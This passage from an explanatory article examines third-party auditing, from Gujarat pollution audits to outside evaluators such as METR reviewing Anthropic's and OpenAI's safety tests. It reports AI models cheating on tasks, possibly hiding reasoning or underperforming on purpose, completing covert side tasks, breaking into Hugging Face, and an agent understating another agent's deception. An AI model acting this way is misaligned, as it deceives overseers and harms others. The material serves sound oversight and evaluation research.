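Of the 34 audit firms working in the second year, 15 had plants under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This suggests that the new rules did more than attract better auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for the whole reduction. The regulator seldom cut off a plant's electricity unless the plant was far over the limit, so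 plants slightly over had little reason to change. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be chance. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings to limit the effect of extreme values, the overall fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, then added incentive pay for everyone under the new rules. They had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether paying auditors from a central pool would have worked by itself.

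Duflo and colleagues think it would not have. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one. An auditor with a generous fee and no back-checks could keep the money and skip the measurements. Back-checks alone might not help much if auditors could still win business by being lenient.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, just when incentive pay began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, though anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could also have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise back-check there, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

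Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the officials choose them, and the rules require a second check of the auditors' work, as J-PAL reported in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. Two years of data can't show whether auditors stay honest under such a system, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the second checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

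### Accountants who mean well

Some of Gujarat's auditors evidently made up their readings. An auditor can also favour a client without knowing it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which participants played the auditor of either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They all read the same information about the company, then privately estimated its value, and were rewarded for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors. They had nothing to gain by inflating these private estimates, so they had probably come to believe them.

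Professional auditors can lose their licences, unlike people playing a role for an hour, but in another experiment they too were more likely to approve ambiguous accounts when they imagined that the company was their client. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome some of this bias, at least where a second person can repeat the measurement. The bias may be harder to overcome in accounting, where an auditor has to judge, for example, whether a struggling customer will pay its bills.

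Some credit rating agencies charge the companies they rate, and others charge investors. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board re-examine a sample of finished audits of listed companies. In 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, they found that the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be right. The figures can't show whether client payment is to blame, because clients pay practically all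 the firms the board inspects.

Client payment has advantages. An auditor sells credibility, which it loses if investors learn that it will sign anything. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that a large audit firm has less reason to please any one client, because it could lose all the others if it were caught misreporting. Investors can sometimes sue an auditor who misled them. A financial auditor also needs time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that any scheme for assigning financial auditors might assign them for more than a year at a time. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

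An auditor that loses its reputation can be ruined, but that threat did not keep the accounting firm Arthur Andersen honest. Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years, and in 2000 Enron paid it about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The firm collapsed in 2002, after Enron's frauds came to light.

Reputation and lawsuits also work only if mistakes come to light. When a company goes bankrupt, people re-examine its audits. If an AI company keeps a model internal, outsiders may never find out that someone vouched for a bad test of it.

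### Anthropic hires a business partner

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

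Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies adopt its Claude models, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

So Accenture has more at stake than its fee. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture could lose sales of its own services built on Claude, even if Anthropic took the criticism well. But Accenture, with annual revenue of about $70 billion, can afford to lose an evaluation contract, and Anthropic has reason not to offend such a large customer. These facts might protect evaluators who want to publish bad news, but they don't give Accenture a reason to want it published. NPR's *This is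 how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent and there is no settled system for funding it. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. It also says that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic expects AI companies to work with several evaluators at once. Faculty has done safety work with OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, according to AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty to scale AI capabilities*.

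Urgency is a good reason to pay an evaluator before a pooled fund exists, but a much weaker one for choosing a business partner.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. Under the letter's conditions, AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. A joint business group looks like the kind of tie these conditions are meant to rule out, though the letter doesn't name Accenture.

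The signatories don't object to a company paying its evaluator a flat fee. But they want funding arrangements that assure evaluators the money will continue after an unflattering report, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. They also want each company to bring in several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree. Their remaining conditions are access as good as that of the company's own senior risk staff, and limits on what the company can withhold from publication.

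Some of the signatories run organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they could benefit from the rule against other business. That rule still makes sense, and the rule about pay would apply to them too.

The Forum also supports the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. Early adopters include the non-profit AI evaluators Transluce, SecureBio and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). The standard is voluntary, but it helps readers see when an evaluator got less than it needed. For example, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it only four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

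### What an unpaid evaluator still needs

METR has gone further than most to avoid depending on AI companies' money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no funding from them or their executives. METR also took no payment from OpenAI for its part in a report on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

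But donors can't give METR access to an unreleased model. METR has disclosed that working with such models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Losing a developer's invitation could hurt METR as much as losing a contract would hurt a paid evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

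Personal ties are a separate problem. Critics of METR, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even if an organisation takes no money from a developer, its employees may have friends at the developer or hope to work there. An evaluator could bar its staff from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave, but that would make it harder to recruit in a field with few experts, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

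A shared outlook is harder to notice because it doesn't require money or personal contact. If evaluators and developers learned the same methods and worry about the same dangers, they may accept the same weak test. A shared outlook can also hurt the company. Evaluators who joined the field because they fear AI may see a threat in an ambiguous transcript that others would read as a harmless mistake.

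### Choosing a remedy

Pooled funding addresses the problem of a company paying its own evaluator. It works best if companies must pay a fixed amount whatever the evaluators find, since otherwise a company could leave the pool after a bad report. But a company that pays into a pool can still refuse access to a particular evaluator.

Having a third party assign the evaluator would deal with that, provided the company had to accept the choice. Gujarat's regulator could require plants to accept their assigned auditors, and it had dozens of audit firms to choose from. AI has far fewer evaluators, and even AISI depends on voluntary agreements. Several American states are moving towards government-approved verifiers, and California has already passed laws on them. Andrew Freedman, whose policy group Fathom proposed the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping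 stuff" to keep clients. He may be right, but a licence alone isn't enough, since Gujarat's regulator had certified every one of the auditors who passed dirty plants, and the plants could still choose among them.

Using several evaluators makes it riskier for any one of them to be lenient, because another may publish a less flattering result. Evaluators from different fields are also less likely to share an outlook. But if the company picks them all and shows them all the same records, their agreement still adds little credibility.

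Back-checks are probably the most promising remedy for a field with so few evaluators, because they repeat only a sample of the work. A company could keep the exact checkpoint and harness from an evaluation and let a second evaluator rerun a random fifth of the tests. If the first evaluator had made up ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the rerun included at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One mismatch would prove little, because a model's answers vary between runs, just as a plant's pollution varied from day to day in Gujarat. A pattern of errors in the company's favour would be much stronger evidence. The second evaluator would also need access that the company couldn't withdraw.

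Planted errors could also show whether evaluators report what they find, as long as the evaluators don't know about the test. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For an AI evaluation, a funder or regulator could plant a serious flaw in a copy of the model or in the company's logs. The company would have to allow this, and the few employees who knew would have to keep it from the evaluator.

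## Can outsiders vouch for an AI company's tests from its documents?

Rerunning even a fifth of a company's tests requires access to the model. A company shares much less in a methodology review, where outsiders only read how it ran the tests and criticise the method. Since October 2025, METR has published several reviews of work by OpenAI and Anthropic based on company documents, each with a fairly full account of what the company showed it.

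### Scores without reasons

AI companies publish test reports when they release a model, but not everyone finds them convincing. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and complained that the companies usually gave scores without explaining why those scores meant that a model was safe. OpenAI, for example, said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had done well on all four biology tests in the report, and had matched or beaten human experts on three of them, but OpenAI didn't say what score would have meant that o3 had crossed that threshold. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

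Stein-Perlman also doubted some of the scores. When other researchers redid some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities turned out to be right, but its tests hadn't justified it. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples for effect, because the companies publish too little for a systematic check.

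One reader replied that high thresholds were defensible because the tests of the time didn't require a long memory or continuous learning, and so made models look more useful than they were. That may be true, but a company relying on this reason should say so. Stein-Perlman allows that companies may have better reasons than they publish. A reviewer with access to private documents can sometimes find out whether they do, but a public critic can't.

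### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. Once weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and anyone can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their choice. So OpenAI itself first tried to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it for biology and computer attacks. It wanted to see whether the model would reach the level that its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls "High". Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as the reason for asking them to criticise the method instead.

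METR describes how the review worked. OpenAI sent METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that had already gone through the same treatment. The reviewers met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions, and then METR wrote its recommendations. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, told METR which recommendations it had followed, and explained why it had rejected the others. METR then compared these answers with the published paper.

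This order has an advantage, because OpenAI could still change the experiment. But METR doesn't list any transcripts from gpt-oss-120b among the materials it received. If some of the final runs had crashed, or a grader had miscounted the answers, METR would probably not have known.

OpenAI also kept the task narrow. A recommendation was in scope only if it would improve elicitation or add a test, mattered for catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could get. METR didn't assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether releasing it was wise. OpenAI didn't ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed, so the review wouldn't cover, for example, a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published its own version. METR's review of gpt-oss therefore doesn't show that METR thought the release was safe.

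METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test that includes finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so the next model's score on it might decide whether OpenAI called that model High. METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune on material closer to the test, and OpenAI added a set of procedures with deliberate errors. METR also asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

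OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to 8: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and not the one on safeguards. METR doesn't explain the difference, but the ninth may be an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR was generous with some of the others. For instance, it had asked for graphs of how biology and cyber scores rose with more computing time, and it counted this as done when OpenAI supplied them for one test.

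The partly addressed recommendation was about Stein-Perlman's main complaint. METR wanted OpenAI to state clearly what results would make a model High. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that for biology and chemistry it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", meaning limits it had set in advance. It didn't show METR the limits, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR can therefore vouch that OpenAI says it has such limits, but not that OpenAI chose them before it saw the results.

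A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR says this led to one material edit and did not change its conclusions. In discussing the thresholds, METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI regards drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. Only someone who had read both versions could have told the public how OpenAI's account had changed, and the change concerned the question on which OpenAI had been least open. Because METR disclosed the edit, readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

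OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers need written approval before they publish, and the contract terms are confidential. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidential information and factual accuracy. Checking for accuracy can prevent mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute findings it dislikes.

### Ten assumptions for Anthropic to confirm

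In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a broader argument than any single test could support. They concluded that there was a very low, though not zero, risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage their users' work of their own accord and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They gave three main reasons: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

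METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic gave METR the report's complete text, a draft of an internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

METR, unlike the public, could therefore compare the complete text with the censored one. It found that Anthropic had marked every cut in place and had removed only details that might help people misuse the models or help competitors. It agreed that these cuts were reasonable. Only two of the hidden details mattered to its own judgement. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute measures training effort and also counts improvements in method, so a large jump would make a surprising new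 ability more likely. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR suggested that Anthropic summarise this material, and the public version now mentions that METR received it.

METR needed many facts about how Anthropic had trained the model that it couldn't establish by reading a report. So it drew up an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training. A third was that the model did not do large amounts of computation between visible pieces of text, because if it did, its written reasoning might reveal little about its plans. The list also included a catch-all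 assumption that Anthropic had shared everything else essential that it knew.

METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the answers. This was a sensible precaution, because employees who knew an answer was false could then object. The public can read the ten assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, and METR is not allowed to say which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

One assumption was about the chain of thought. If a model's rewards in training depend on how its reasoning reads, the model can learn to write innocent reasoning while it goes on misbehaving. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's main disagreement with the final version was that it thought Opus 4 could in theory have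 bad aims without ever writing them down, though it considered this unlikely.

The correction is good evidence that a checklist can be useful even when nobody is lying. Anthropic's first answer was wrong, and a request for details got somebody to check it. But Anthropic found the mistake, not METR. If Anthropic had looked less carefully or kept quiet, METR would have had no way of knowing.

Asking the company doesn't help if it hasn't discovered the problem yet. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic later reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of its Mythos model to the reward system. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for a long time. Until Anthropic discovered the error, an honest employee would have given a reviewer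 the wrong answer.

METR tried to test the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. This is very little evidence, because if one in five of the employees with relevant knowledge had known of a problem, a single interview would have had an 80% chance of missing it. Ten interviews would have had about an 11% chance of missing it, but only if METR chose the people at random, which it can't do with volunteers.

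METR also could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute. It saw the figures and some of the method, but not the records that would have shown whether the figures were right. The public therefore relied on METR, which relied on Anthropic, for one of the two hidden details that mattered most.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. Anthropic then dealt with many of the criticisms, and the published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues. A reader who sees only the published review can't tell how good the report was before METR read it.

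### The report as it first arrived

METR solved this problem in its next review. Anthropic sent it a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March that removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR reviewed each version separately and recommends reading its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in the version that covers the original report. The original report probably gives a better idea of what Anthropic's reports are like when no outsider reviews them.

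METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two major criticisms of the evidence were that Anthropic tested the model's behaviour in artificial situations, which the model might have recognised as tests, and that Anthropic offered little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

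METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, and it marked each criticism that it dropped or softened because of a private answer. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. METR had also asked whether the model wrote openly about its decisions to cheat when a task was impossible. Anthropic said that it generally did, and METR removed the issue, apparently because of that answer.

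Opus 4.6 did worryingly well on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, Anthropic said that the experiments had flaws and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught. That seems right, because a correction that makes a model look safer is still evidence that the company makes mistakes.

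METR's best reason to doubt Anthropic's behaviour tests came from results METR had produced itself rather than from Anthropic's documents. In its tests of software skills, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The equipment and the method of detecting cheating differed between the two, so the figures don't prove that the newer model cheats more. But METR also had other examples of mild misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and it reasoned that there might be more that nobody had found.

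### What sixteen employees thought

In May 2026 METR published its most critical review so far. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its harness, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought it could.

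METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several flaws in one such survey. METR obtained the questions, and the lowest probability available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 40% and at 1% would therefore have ticked the same box, although a 40% chance would hardly make the risk very low. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted whether people can judge such things well, because its earlier research had found that software developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

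At first, five of the 16 did not answer "unlikely". Three said that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged all five to clarify their answers. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

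Even without any pressure, following up only the worrying answers biases the result, because it can correct only the mistakes that made the model look dangerous. Some of the 11 people who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider.

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research. But a model that did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction could still speed up AI development enormously, and that might be dangerous too.

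Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. Its own tests persuaded it, as did the fact that people outside Anthropic had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Readers of a company's report on a restricted model lack outside evidence to check it against. METR noted that its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 didn't apply to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that wasn't open to the public. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and let an internal team read the passages removed from the public report. Such a team can find mistakes, but it doesn't give readers a source outside the company. METR says that without outside evidence on Opus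 4.6, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if Anthropic hadn't supplied enough.

The review also came too late to affect the decision to release the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, began sharing material for the review in March, and received the finished text on 27 April. METR's advice could still improve the next survey.

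### Better at finding faults than at reassuring

The table sorts the main findings of the four reviews by what they rest on.

| Review | METR saw | METR inferred | METR took on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | The draft and published papers, a description of the training data, o4-mini transcripts | OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations | OpenAI set its thresholds in advance; the results for gpt-oss-120b are accurate |
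| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The complete report, an internal review, some test data | The cuts are reasonable; the risk is very low; the model might hide bad aims | The checklist answers, apart from one interview; the compute estimates; no whistleblower had reported a breach related to sabotage |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Five passages cut from the public version, cheating in METR's own tests | The risk is very low; Anthropic's tests may miss misbehaviour | Staff checked the tasks that the scan missed; the model reasons openly about cheating |
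| Opus 4.6 research, May 2026 | The survey questions, METR's own test results | The survey can't support the conclusion, but the conclusion is right | What the five employees said when Anthropic contacted them |

Most of METR's criticisms rest on things it saw. Anyone who reads the survey question can confirm that a survey whose lowest answer option is "less than 50%" can't show that a risk is very low, however honestly the company ran it. Reassurance depends much more on the last column. An argument that a model is safe can fail because of a single wrong fact about its training, and METR had to ask Anthropic for those facts. A document review is therefore stronger evidence when it finds a fault than when it finds none.

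This also answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint. The reviewers made OpenAI improve its elicitation and got Anthropic to explain some results it had left unexplained. METR said publicly when a company's evidence didn't support its conclusion. But METR couldn't make OpenAI reveal its thresholds, and when private answers settled an objection, readers learned that METR was satisfied but not always why.

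In all three reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed with the company's main conclusion. Three agreements are too few to show how often METR would confirm a false conclusion. METR was willing to call the evidence inadequate, which counts in its favour, since a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have left that out.

Anthropic could also have stopped METR from publishing either of the 2026 reviews. It didn't, although METR reworded one minor criticism of the sabotage report to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. A veto makes favourable reviews less convincing, as selective publication does. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly throughout each review that it was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if either had gone unpublished. METR wants companies to give up the veto and keep only the right to remove sensitive details.

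### After the May review

METR has since put more of its effort into assessing whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, calls regular assessments of a company much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned AI than reports on a single model at its release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and one METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks. Even with this access, METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

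On 14 August Anthropic published a new Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought better of Anthropic for disclosing so much, as long as it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders who read only the public version have to assume that it was not. MCNAIR (2026) conducted an outside review of how Anthropic assessed the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, and called for independent risk assessments and new tests developed with third parties.

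The August report disclosed a gap that a document review might easily have missed. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon were not running on 133 million chats with contractors. METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February report. But even a reviewer who had read them might have learned only that the filters existed, and would have needed usage records to see where they were switched off. If Anthropic had been required to confirm on a checklist that the filters covered every group of users, somebody might have looked, as somebody did when METR asked about training pressure.

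## What can evaluators vouch for from inside an AI company?

An evaluator working inside an AI company could look up usage records that a document reviewer doesn't see, if the company gave her access to the right system. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting such evaluators, on quite different terms.

### The model, the facts and the time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a company can give an outside evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time.

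An evaluator's access to the model ranges from none before release to full access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all the model's internal activity and fine-tune it. The difference can be large. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator who asks 100 times will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), but one who can read the probabilities may see it after asking once.

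Relevant information includes the training data, the company's own test results and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators have often had little time. The British evaluator Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more than 20 business days, an evaluator can design tests for the particular model, fix any that break and rerun them.

Companies have reasons to limit access. An outsider can use a model's word probabilities to work out its size, and an evaluator who serves several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file, can address most of these risks. They combine the three dimensions into three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, partly because the European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires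 "appropriate" access without defining it.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranks near the bottom of the scale for access to the model and somewhat higher for access to information. METR (2026) used the model through an API, saw its raw chain of thought, and also had a version without safeguards. OpenAI provided a guide to the harness and answered a questionnaire, but its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. An evaluator can have plenty of access on all three dimensions and still not be free to report what she found.

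### Reconstructing a week in July

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, went to OpenAI to find out what its agents had done. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Nobody was going to repeat the event, so the three had to work from the records, as accident investigators do.

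OpenAI had planned for the team to spend two days on its premises. The data turned out to have gaps, so OpenAI invited the team back twice to see more and run further experiments, for six days in all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI said that it had shut down the main model, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers too. This was understandable, since the model had just broken into another company, but it meant that the team could not test whether the model would behave the same way in a slightly different situation. The team could therefore establish what the agents did and wrote much better than why they did it.

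The team had no access to the model that mattered most, and its three members had six days to examine far more transcripts than they could read. They gave much of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI paid for the computing, which the team estimated at about $400,000 at list prices. The agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident.

The team's report warned that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, as saying afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In one case, an agent summarised a transcript without making clear that the behaviour in it was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second agent to check, it replied that the first agent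 might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was.

Several readers objected to this method, saying that if AI models ever did cooperate against the people overseeing them, an investigation that relied on one of those models would fail just when it was needed. The team had no specific evidence that either agent had understated the deception on purpose. But an agent that tends to read other agents charitably can mislead an investigator without intending to, and a second agent built on the same model will probably share that tendency.

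One reader asked whether the team could have used another company's models, which would at least have behaved differently. People could also check the agents by reading a random sample of the transcripts, as monitors do with patient records. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to read transcripts need evaluation too.

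Readers also complained about the scope, saying the team could look only at 7 to 13 July and answer only set questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact the report. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team come back when the first data proved inadequate, and that the alternative was OpenAI's account alone. That seems right, but the restriction on dates matters because a team that may examine only one week can vouch only for what it found in that week, and cannot say whether the same thing happened in June.

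### The case for moving in

The July investigators arrived after the damage was done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for placing evaluators inside companies beforehand. Some of the risk lies in how a company uses its models internally: what its agents can access, what monitors them, and whether anyone responds to alarms. Most outside testers can't see any of this because they examine a checkpoint through an interface.

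Charnock and colleagues would start with three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. For monitoring, an evaluator would ask whether the monitors cover the activity that matters. She could use tracing, a method from financial auditing, to look for each job in the computers' automatic job log in the company's monitoring records. This might reveal a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters.

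The paper also argues that a company can safely show more to someone working in its offices, on a company computer, than it would ever send out. Governments already place inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring agents. A similar pilot ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. METR had far more information for this pilot than for its June evaluation, and three weeks instead of six days.

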